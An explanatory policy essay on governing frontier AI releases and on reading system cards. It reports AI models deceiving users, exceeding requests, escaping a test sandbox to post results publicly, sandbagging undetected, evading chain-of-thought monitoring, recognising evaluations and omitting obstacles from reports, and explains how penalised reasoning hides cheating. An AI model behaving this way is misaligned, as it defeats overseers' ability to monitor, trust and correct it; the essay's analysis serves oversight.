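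Legal force raises the stakes of appointments. Kennedy replaced the whole of ACIP, surely in part because of its power over insurance coverage. In a harsher example from central banking, Turkey's President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. But weak powers don't make a body safe. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice-chair of the transport safety board, although the law allows presidents to dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

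Fixed terms help only if they are hard to cut short. The task force's members had staggered four-year terms, which should have stopped any one secretary from choosing all of them at once, but the secretary could dismiss them at will. Members of the Monetary Policy Committee can lose their seats early only on narrow grounds, such as missing meetings for more than three months or becoming unfit to serve, so a chancellor who dislikes their votes has to wait for their terms to end.

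## Whether AI advisory bodies should have binding authority

Developers still decide whether to release most frontier models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. When the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped the launch, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had also gone beyond what people asked without checking for further directions. Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that these faults were especially awkward because the model's main improvement was supposed to be working without human help.

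A company that cancels a launch in such a competitive market is clearly prepared to act on its own tests. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or its rivals have released other models with similar faults. OpenAI also had GPT-6.2 Astra ready 50 days later, and a company with no replacement coming might go ahead with the launch.

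### Powers to obtain information, delay a release or forbid one

People who argue about binding authority over AI often have different powers in mind.

| Power | Example from 2026 | Cost of using it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model | Staff time, and a risk that secrets leak |
| Delay a release | OpenAI made significant changes at the US government's request before releasing its Sol model in the summer | Lost sales, and a later start for useful applications |
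| Forbid a release or withdraw a model | The US export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use in June | Customers lose a product they may depend on |

The Sol example in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) shows that a government can slow a release without formal power to do so. OpenAI objected that the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had found, but made the changes anyway.

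An advisory body's other powers depend on its power to obtain information, even though that one sounds the weakest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) points out that companies in the United States give testers access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A panel that could forbid a release but couldn't examine the model would have to rely on the developer's own report.

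Delaying a model's release can also amount to banning it. In 2026, developers replaced their leading models so quickly that a 90-day delay could have kept a model off the market until it was out of date.

### The case for binding power

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the US government to have the power to block the release of dangerous AI models. In an essay published on 10 June 2026, he called for mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. He compared dangerous models to unsafe aircraft, which the government doesn't allow to fly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Anthropic maintained this position two days later, when the June directive affected its own models.

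The best argument for binding authority is that developers are racing each other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and says progress is outpacing understanding. If only one developer follows expensive advice, it may lose customers to a competitor that ignores it. A rule that binds them all removes much of that penalty, so a cautious company might welcome it. Voluntary advice leaves the competitive pressure in place, and American railways showed how long an industry can put off an expensive safety measure.

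Companies also judge their own work. Yoshua Bengio has called for independent audits of whether companies meet common standards, and for "a clear and precise roadmap to transition from a voluntary to a mandatory model" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

Finally, a company or its government can withdraw voluntary access, as happened to Britain in September. A developer is most likely to refuse a test when it expects a bad result, which is when the test would be most useful.

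One argument against binding authority is that companies already face other pressures, such as bad publicity and lawsuits. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, accepts that disclosure and liability may be enough for most risks. They work much less well for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack and a published warning doesn't stop anyone from releasing the model.

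### The case against it

Weaknesses in the science of evaluation matter more when a test result can block a product. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models reach the top of a benchmark's scale, that testers don't report the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate may be out of date as soon as the model changes. Khan adds that there is no accepted method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A veto on those grounds would rest mainly on experts' judgement.

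Supporters of binding power can reply that cyber capabilities are easier to test, so a law could start there. Poor tests can't show that a model is safe either, so the underlying disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Amodei's comparison with aircraft puts that burden on the manufacturer, but aircraft inspectors have much better tests.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the June 2026 proposal that Khan examines, argues that representative government should decide how society manages these risks. It would require the US testing centre, then called CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

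The democratic objection to giving an expert panel binding authority is sound. Britain's interest-rate committee can make binding decisions because elected politicians set its inflation target. No legislature has decided how much extra risk of a cyberattack is acceptable in return for a better AI model, so a panel with a veto would have to make that choice itself. But the objection is an odd reason to leave the decision to companies, because voters have even less say in choosing a company's managers than in choosing a panel of experts.

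One concern about binding authority is capture. The largest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Start-ups would find it much harder, and critics fear that safety rules could protect the biggest companies from competition. Khan similarly argues that expert bodies that update their own standards are always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology.

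Politicians could capture such a body as well. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the June directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control.

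Supporters of binding authority can answer that companies and politicians already have influence under voluntary arrangements, where it is harder to see. American agencies that make binding rules generally have to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, which leaves a record of capture even though it doesn't prevent it.

One objection to binding authority is delay. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a rival to the best American systems in July, David Sacks blamed the push for government approval of models and said that America was "tying itself in knots". Hassabis's answer is to apply the same tests to every frontier model on the US market, whatever its country of origin. That would protect American companies from unfair competition at home, though Kahn notes that it wouldn't cover a model a foreign government built for its own military.

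Blocking a model can create danger as well as prevent it. Just Security reports that allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the June directive cut off their access. The controls lasted only 18 days, but some European politicians took them as a warning not to depend on American technology, and that loss of trust will be harder to reverse.

Opponents of binding authority can cite this episode to show how much harm a hasty decision can do, while supporters can point out that the government made the decision without an expert panel, a published standard or a formal process. Just Security treats the episode as further evidence that the United States needs a regulatory system.

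These objections are strongest against a panel that can permanently forbid releases on its own authority. They have much less force against a right to examine models, and only some force against the power to delay a release briefly.

### Legal limits in the United States and Europe

After *Kennedy v. Braidwood*, an expert panel with power over AI companies would need either Senate-confirmed members or a Senate-confirmed official who could overrule it. Confirming members would be slow, and senators would probably ask about more than the nominees' technical skill.

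Giving public power to a private body raises a separate problem. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a new coal law that let industry boards propose prices and a government commission approve, reject or change them. Private experts can therefore help to regulate an industry, but a public authority has to stay in control.

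Courts still apply this rule. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't freely change them. Congress gave the commission that power the following month. In 2024 another appeals court held that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers, probably can't expel a firm before the government has had a chance to review the decision.

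In a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, finds a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority over AI. The argument is that the government lacks expertise and moves slowly. But he warns that advocates may overlook the constitutional barriers and the repeated failures of self-regulation in other industries.

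A president probably couldn't create a binding body by executive order alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, has explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory bodies. Kahn writes that it is the only federal agency with this power, which is a slight overstatement because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders. The laws behind both arrangements concern financial markets, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law for AI.

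European law has a comparable limit called the Meroni doctrine, after a 1958 case about scrap metal. The forerunner of the European Commission had let two private bodies run a system of payments that kept scrap prices down. The European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission's forerunner could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that a court could check against objective criteria, not wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy.

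The court applied the doctrine less strictly in 2014. Britain had challenged a law that let an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, ban short selling (a way of betting that a share's price will fall) when the practice threatened financial stability. The court upheld the power because the law set detailed conditions for using it.

The EU could therefore probably give a public agency power to delay a model on narrow technical grounds. Giving the same power to the EU's scientific panel would be riskier, because it is a group of individual experts rather than an agency. If the panel could decide whether a recall is "necessary and appropriate", the test in the AI Act, it would have much more discretion than the court has usually allowed.

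### Comply or explain

A comply-or-explain rule, which requires the government to follow an advisory body's recommendation or publicly explain why it won't, raises few constitutional problems because the government still makes the decision. But the government would have to publish its reasons within days, since a response after 90 days would often come after the model's successor had been released.

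OpenAI's proposal would apply a similar rule to developers. A company that released a model after a critical government evaluation would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". The explanation could still be useful, because journalists, customers and courts could hold the company to it.

The larger weakness of OpenAI's proposal is that a developer could release its model without penalty if the government missed the testing deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers. The rule would be weakest when several companies released models at once. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. That would protect the public better but would also let a government delay companies by underfunding its own testers, so the law would need to limit the number of extensions.

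Khan reads a bipartisan draft bill in the House as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. She thinks the main costs would be scarce experts and classified computing facilities.

### A temporary hold that lapses

A temporary hold would let experts quickly stop a model's release for a fixed period, such as three weeks. The hold would end automatically unless a politician confirmed it and took responsibility for the longer delay.

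The EU's power over short selling works in a similar way, because a ban expires after three months at most unless the agency renews it. An American version would need a Senate-confirmed official who could cancel the hold at any time. A good law would also do the following:

- require a large majority of the panel and a written finding about a specific capability
- give the developer the evidence on the first day, so that it can fix the fault or challenge the test
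- forbid a second hold on the same model without new evidence
- make the official publish reasons for confirming the hold or letting it lapse

The last requirement addresses the pressure on officials both to let holds expire and to confirm them. An official who wants to please the industry could quietly let a hold expire. One who fears blame for a disaster might confirm every hold, because the public rarely hears about the benefits of a model that isn't released.

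A hold on release also does not affect models that a company uses only internally. Kahn reports that in July OpenAI described an unreleased model that had spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in its restricted test environment so that it could post results on a public website. OpenAI paused its internal use of that model. In August it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A panel that could act only on public releases would have had no authority over either decision.

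### Power over technical thresholds only

Legislators could also define a legal duty themselves and let experts decide which test results trigger it. For example, a law could require extra security for any model that can attack a well-defended network without human help. The experts would choose the test and the score that triggers the requirement.

Hassabis proposes a standards body that would decide which benchmark scores make a model "Frontier-class" and would update its evaluations perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. Models below the threshold would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

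Experts would set the threshold before they knew which company it would affect, so they would be under less pressure to let a particular model through. The arrangement also resembles Britain's vaccine committee, which applies a cost limit but did not have to make the political decision about where to set it.

But Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous. If developers supply the measurements, a law written by Congress could enforce the industry's own view of the risk. Quarterly updates would also be difficult because the usual American procedure for changing binding rules often takes a year or more. Congress could allow a faster procedure with a short comment period, but smaller companies and campaign groups would then find it harder than the big developers to respond in time.

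### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. Legislators in California, where most of the leading developers are based, removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

Requiring audits gives outsiders access to information without giving them power over releases. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures and whether the right people see bad test results. Their findings stay useful longer than a test score for one model, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its products. But a yearly audit is too slow to catch a particular dangerous release.

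Khan's comments on the audits in OpenAI's proposal apply to most laws of this kind. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to keep the contract. An audit against the company's own framework can also show that the company followed it without showing that the framework was adequate. Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone independent select them.

Also, few people are qualified to do the work. Government agencies often rely on private assessors when there are too many companies for their own staff to inspect. Since the United States has only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government staff could do the job faster and more independently than private auditors could. The US testing centre would need far more people first, but so would the auditors.

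Congress may override the Illinois duty before the first audit. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws nationally, including annual audits, and then override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode the state laws before the federal system was working, developers could face weaker duties for several years.

### An industry body under government supervision

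The proposal with the most support from AI companies is a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. US law requires most brokerage firms to join and fund FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

Hassabis proposed an AI version on 14 July 2026. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and even Sacks responded favourably.

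The White House considered a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The companies continued without the order, and in September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

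In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the Super Intelligence Force to let the six companies that signed the White House accord form a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, has experience of supervising FINRA from his time as chair of the SEC.

Nguyen doesn't think people would trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He wants a second class of members, including government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and hospitals that use frontier models. These members would advise on the standards. If the companies rejected their advice, the members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. A national laboratory or similar research centre would tell the organisation which security risks to measure.

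Nguyen also proposed, with Tabassi and Duffy, that only funds from outside the industry should pay for deciding what "safe" means, while developers should pay for shared testing equipment. The three compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the firms that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies gave high ratings to many bad investments.

FINRA's record is mixed. Public members must outnumber industry representatives on its board, but Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on investors' lawsuits. In the first year that FINRA could label brokerages as high-risk, it labelled none, although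 SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A count of zero is hard to defend, even though SLCG's clients have an interest in finding fault with brokers.

An AI body might do worse than FINRA, which has thousands of members and can punish one without losing much of its income or expertise. If an AI body had only six members, each would supply a large part of its budget and of the staff who understand the tests. A company could also suspect that its rivals were using a safety review to delay its product.

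Steele (2026) concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*). That seems right. An industry body could write testing methods and share news of security flaws faster than most governments, but the power to stop a release should belong to people whose budget doesn't depend on the developers.

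### Ten days before a release

Suppose a company called Eastmere plans to release a model on 13 May 2027. On 3 May an expert panel with pre-release access finds that the model can break into the software that controls water-treatment plants. Eastmere thinks its safeguards will stop customers from using this ability and wants to release the model on schedule.

The company and the rules below are invented. In the first two versions, a minister has the legal power to order a delay. In the third, developers need clearance from an industry body, and a government overseer must review any refusal before it takes effect.

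| | Comply or explain | Temporary hold | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experts do | Advise the minister on 4 May to delay the release | Vote on 4 May to stop the release until 25 May | Advise the body's independent directors, who refuse clearance on 7 May |
| Who decides next | The minister must order a delay or publish reasons for refusing by 11 May | The minister must confirm the hold by 25 May or let it lapse | The overseer must confirm or reverse the refusal by 12 May |
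| If the official does nothing | Eastmere releases the model on 13 May | Eastmere can release the model on 25 May | The refusal has no effect, and Eastmere releases the model on 13 May |

Now suppose the panel has raised a false alarm. It tested the model on a copy of the control software with some security features switched off, and the attack would fail against a real plant. Under comply or explain, if the minister spots the mistake by her deadline, Eastmere still has two days to prepare its launch and loses nothing. If she doesn't, she may order a long delay on bad evidence.

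Unless the minister can end it early, the temporary hold delays Eastmere by 12 days even if someone finds the error the next morning. That would be about a sixth of the 75 days that GPT-6 Astra had before its successor appeared. The company might reasonably ask for compensation, but a panel that had to pay for every false alarm would soon become too cautious about ordering holds. Under the industry body, the overseer could correct the mistake before the launch, but it might trust the directors because it would have only five days to learn the technical details.

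The opposite mistake is more serious. Suppose the panel repeats its test, gives the model too little time to find a way in, and withdraws its warning. Eastmere releases the model on 13 May, and a criminal gang uses it to shut down a city's water supply. None of the three designs would have prevented this, because each relies on the panel's warning. If the panel had voted before repeating the test, the temporary hold would at least have left time for a longer one. People would also suspect the industry body, fairly or not, of being lenient with a company that helped fund it.

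The government would then need the power to withdraw the model, whichever design it had chosen. But if the developer had published the weights, withdrawing the model wouldn't remove the gang's copy. A panel should therefore need less evidence to delay a model when the developer plans to publish its weights.

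## How to read a system card

An expert panel with ten days to judge a new model would probably start with its system card, which is usually the most detailed public account of what the model can do and how its developer tested it. The developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and sells the model, but a policymaker can still learn a lot from the card in an hour or two by reading it in the right order.

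### From two pages to more than 300

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each machine-learning model, covering its intended uses, the data behind it and its accuracy for different groups of people. One example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A single accuracy score would have hidden this difference.

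A buyer could use such a two-page card to decide whether a model suited a particular job, but language models have far too many uses for a card that short to cover. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card of about 60 pages, describing the dangerous answers early versions had given and what the company had done about them.

A system card covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, and a test result for one may not apply to the other. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2.

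Cards have also become very long. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and even a regular reader of cards skipped parts of it (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A modern card is more like a company's case that it was right to release a model, with the evidence attached, than a product label.

### What a card contains in 2026

Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards have most of the same parts, but in a different order. The examples below come from their autumn cards, some through the commentaries *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

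| Part | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which models and safeguards the card covers | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model |
| Capability tests | Skills that could help or harm people | How much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone |
| Threshold decisions | Whether the model has reached a level that triggers extra safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra is at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry |
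| Safeguards | What prevents misuse or catches bad behaviour | OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools |
| Behaviour tests | Whether the model deceives people or ignores limits | What GPT-6 Astra tells users when its search tool is broken |
| Outside testing | Who else examined the model, and for what | Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment |
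| Stated limits | What the results can't establish | OpenAI warns that seeing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable |

The document that contains a model's safety results can be hard to find. OpenAI put the results for GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) updated the results for two other models in early October, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covered a life-sciences model about three weeks later. The launch announcement does not replace these documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section on safety and alignment, but it comes near the end.

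### An order for reading

1. Find the threshold decisions.
2. Compare them with those in the previous card.
3. Check how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability.
4. See who ran each test.
5. Look for saturated tests, on which the model scores so close to the maximum that they can no longer measure improvement.
6. Note what is missing.

Threshold decisions come first because they determine which safeguards the company's own rules require, and their exact wording matters. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but judged it to be below CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A minister who heard only that the model was below CB-2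 would have missed both points.

It also helps to ask what result would have changed the decision. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had teams work on difficult research tasks with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold, but asks how much higher the numbers would have to be to cross it.

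Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's judgment, in the same card, that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the company's threshold for automated AI research. A few days earlier METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times. Both the judgment and the estimate could be right, depending on how much acceleration the threshold allows, and a card ought to make that limit clear.

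Comparing a card with the previous one shows what the company decided last time and whether it has since become less confident. The older card's scores are less useful because developers change their tests and graders, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare its new results directly with those in older cards. The new card's figures for earlier models are a safer basis for comparison. Experienced readers also concentrate on changes, as *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* does with a card of more than 200 pages.

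A good card lists which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and which effort setting the testers used, so that readers can judge how hard the testers tried. The effort setting controls how long a model works on a problem, and the highest one isn't always best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max effort", but the company corrected this to "high effort" two days after publication.

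A company's conclusion deserves more trust if outsiders ran some of the tests or could repeat them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* used public evidence to examine how Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. One concern was that Anthropic relied on labour-intensive tests. These can be more realistic than automated tests, but few outsiders could afford to repeat them for every new model.

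A test is saturated when models get nearly full marks on it. A saturated test of dangerous knowledge can no longer help to rule out danger, and a saturated test of safe behaviour may have become too easy. Developers replace saturated tests, but the replacements have no track record. The GPT-6.2 card included several biology tests that were new to Turner. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model has to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model should not have seen the answers in training, but the sample is small.

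The last step is to list what the company left out. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep these details secret, but without them outsiders can't easily estimate how much computing power went into training a model, and some laws depend on that figure.

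### How a falling number can mislead

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat. The reasoning becomes less reliable evidence if the developer penalises the model during training for what it writes there.

Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for every shortcut it mentions. Afterwards the model still takes 100 shortcuts but mentions only 40.

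The model cheats just as often as before, but the number of openly discussed shortcuts has fallen by more than half. A minister who saw only that fall would probably think the model had become more honest, but testers are now much less likely to notice when it cheats. Many researchers therefore advise developers not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

When a system card reports a drop in bad behaviour, the reader should check whether the testers measured what the model did or only what it wrote, and whether the developer trained the model on the same measure.

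### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, is a good one to practise on because it includes unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones and compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main threshold decision, that Astra has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, appears in the summary on page 4. The full assessment starts on page 71, after long sections on health, behaviour and monitoring, so anyone who reads from the front may give up before reaching it. In response to the decision, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, required it to pass alignment tests before internal use, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. *Path to Astra* also describes OpenAI's plan to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first.

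The clearest improvement over the previous generation is in resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an AI agent will read. On OpenAI's test, the defence rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This gain of less than four percentage points reduced successful attacks from about one in 27 tries to about one in 480. An attacker who can try thousands of times may still succeed.

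The jailbreak comparison is less fair. OpenAI had AI models write a fixed set of prompts to break through the defences of earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI discloses this. The gap between Astra and Sol therefore probably exaggerates the progress. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's high score more convincing.

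When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the fall could come from Astra revealing less. Anyone who reports the fall in flags should therefore mention that finding too.

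OpenAI's testers tried fairly hard to break Astra's safeguards. In one test, automated attackers could read each answer and adjust their approach, and OpenAI counted the defence as successful only if the model resisted every attempt. The testers also switched off the extra protections that ordinary users face. We can be less sure that they drew out the model's full ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, the model could do so without detection. This shows that the usual monitoring might not catch a model that sandbagged its real tests, but it doesn't show that Astra did, because OpenAI had asked for the behaviour.

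OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, worked with OpenAI on prompt injection. Only about four of the first 70 pages cover outside tests of alignment and monitoring by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

Some tests can show little further improvement because models already score near the maximum. Astra scored 99.99% on resisting users who try to override higher-priority instructions from OpenAI or a developer. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

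The section on data and training gives no figure for the model's size, the amount of data or the computing power used. OpenAI also warns, fairly, that the model's error rates on difficult prompts don't represent normal use, so a minister can't use them to estimate how often the model causes harm.

OpenAI changed the card after publication, so an adviser should record the date of the version they used. On 9 September it added detail about the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their graders, which made the card less reassuring than the 3 September version.

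On 30 September, an adviser could have reduced all this to five lines:

1. OpenAI's most capable public model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step.
2. OpenAI is giving selected testers the first access to advanced cybersecurity work, and monitors the model whenever it uses tools.
3. The model resists hidden malicious instructions far better than its predecessor, with a failure rate of about 0.2% instead of 3.8%, but persistent attackers may still get through.
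4. The model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and can deliberately do badly on tests without detection when told to.
5. OpenAI ran most of these tests, so ask the AI Security Institute whether it agrees, and ask power, water and hospital operators how fast they can fix new flaws.

The adviser would have had to revise the brief seven weeks later, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. The brief would also need a separate line on the model's High rating for AI self-improvement.

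### Weaknesses that careful reading can't fix

The most obvious problem with system cards is that companies are reporting on their own models. OpenAI's willingness to publish bad results is a good sign, but readers can't tell whether a company ran other tests and left them out. Even an honest company may stop looking for faults once it has enough good results to justify a launch.

Some system cards have come out after the model was released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. Anthropic and OpenAI published their main cards on launch day in autumn 2026, but outsiders still had no time to comment before people started using the models.

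Companies also use different methods. OpenAI's High and Critical levels don't correspond to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, so a minister can't rank two models by comparing their thresholds. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with a three-page template. A shared template would make it easier to spot missing details, but companies could still run different tests.

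Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because they may behave well only when they think someone is checking. Mowshowitz expects alignment tests to become more misleading, and thinks OpenAI is losing ground if a new model only matches the old one's scores. He may be too pessimistic, but an unchanged score is less reassuring than it looks if the new model is better at spotting tests. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks.

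*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The index had new criteria and included several companies for the first time, so the fall doesn't mean every company became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Much of this is also missing from the 2026 cards.

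A high disclosure score doesn't mean that a model is safe. IBM could explain its models very thoroughly, but those models were not among the most capable or dangerous. A government should use a disclosure index to decide what to ask a company, and use other evidence to assess risk.

In a 2024 analysis of about 32,000 model cards on the website Hugging Face, Liang and colleagues found that developers usually filled in the section on training but often neglected those on limitations and evaluation. Most of those models were far less powerful than GPT-6 Astra, but the pattern is still a useful warning because people tend to leave out the parts that are hard to write or might put off users.

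### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU all regulate what developers must disclose.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, to companies that sign |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Includes a safety framework | Summaries, when needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
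| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a system card. Developers must publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far they used outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the nature of what they removed, as far as secrecy allows.

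Publishing a card three weeks late, as Google did in 2025, could now break California's SB 53. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outsiders will struggle to check that number if the developer keeps the model's size and training data secret. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not set a minimum standard for the tests, so a company could comply with an accurate summary of weak tests.

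New York's law largely follows California's but gives companies much less time to report most incidents. Both laws apply their main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

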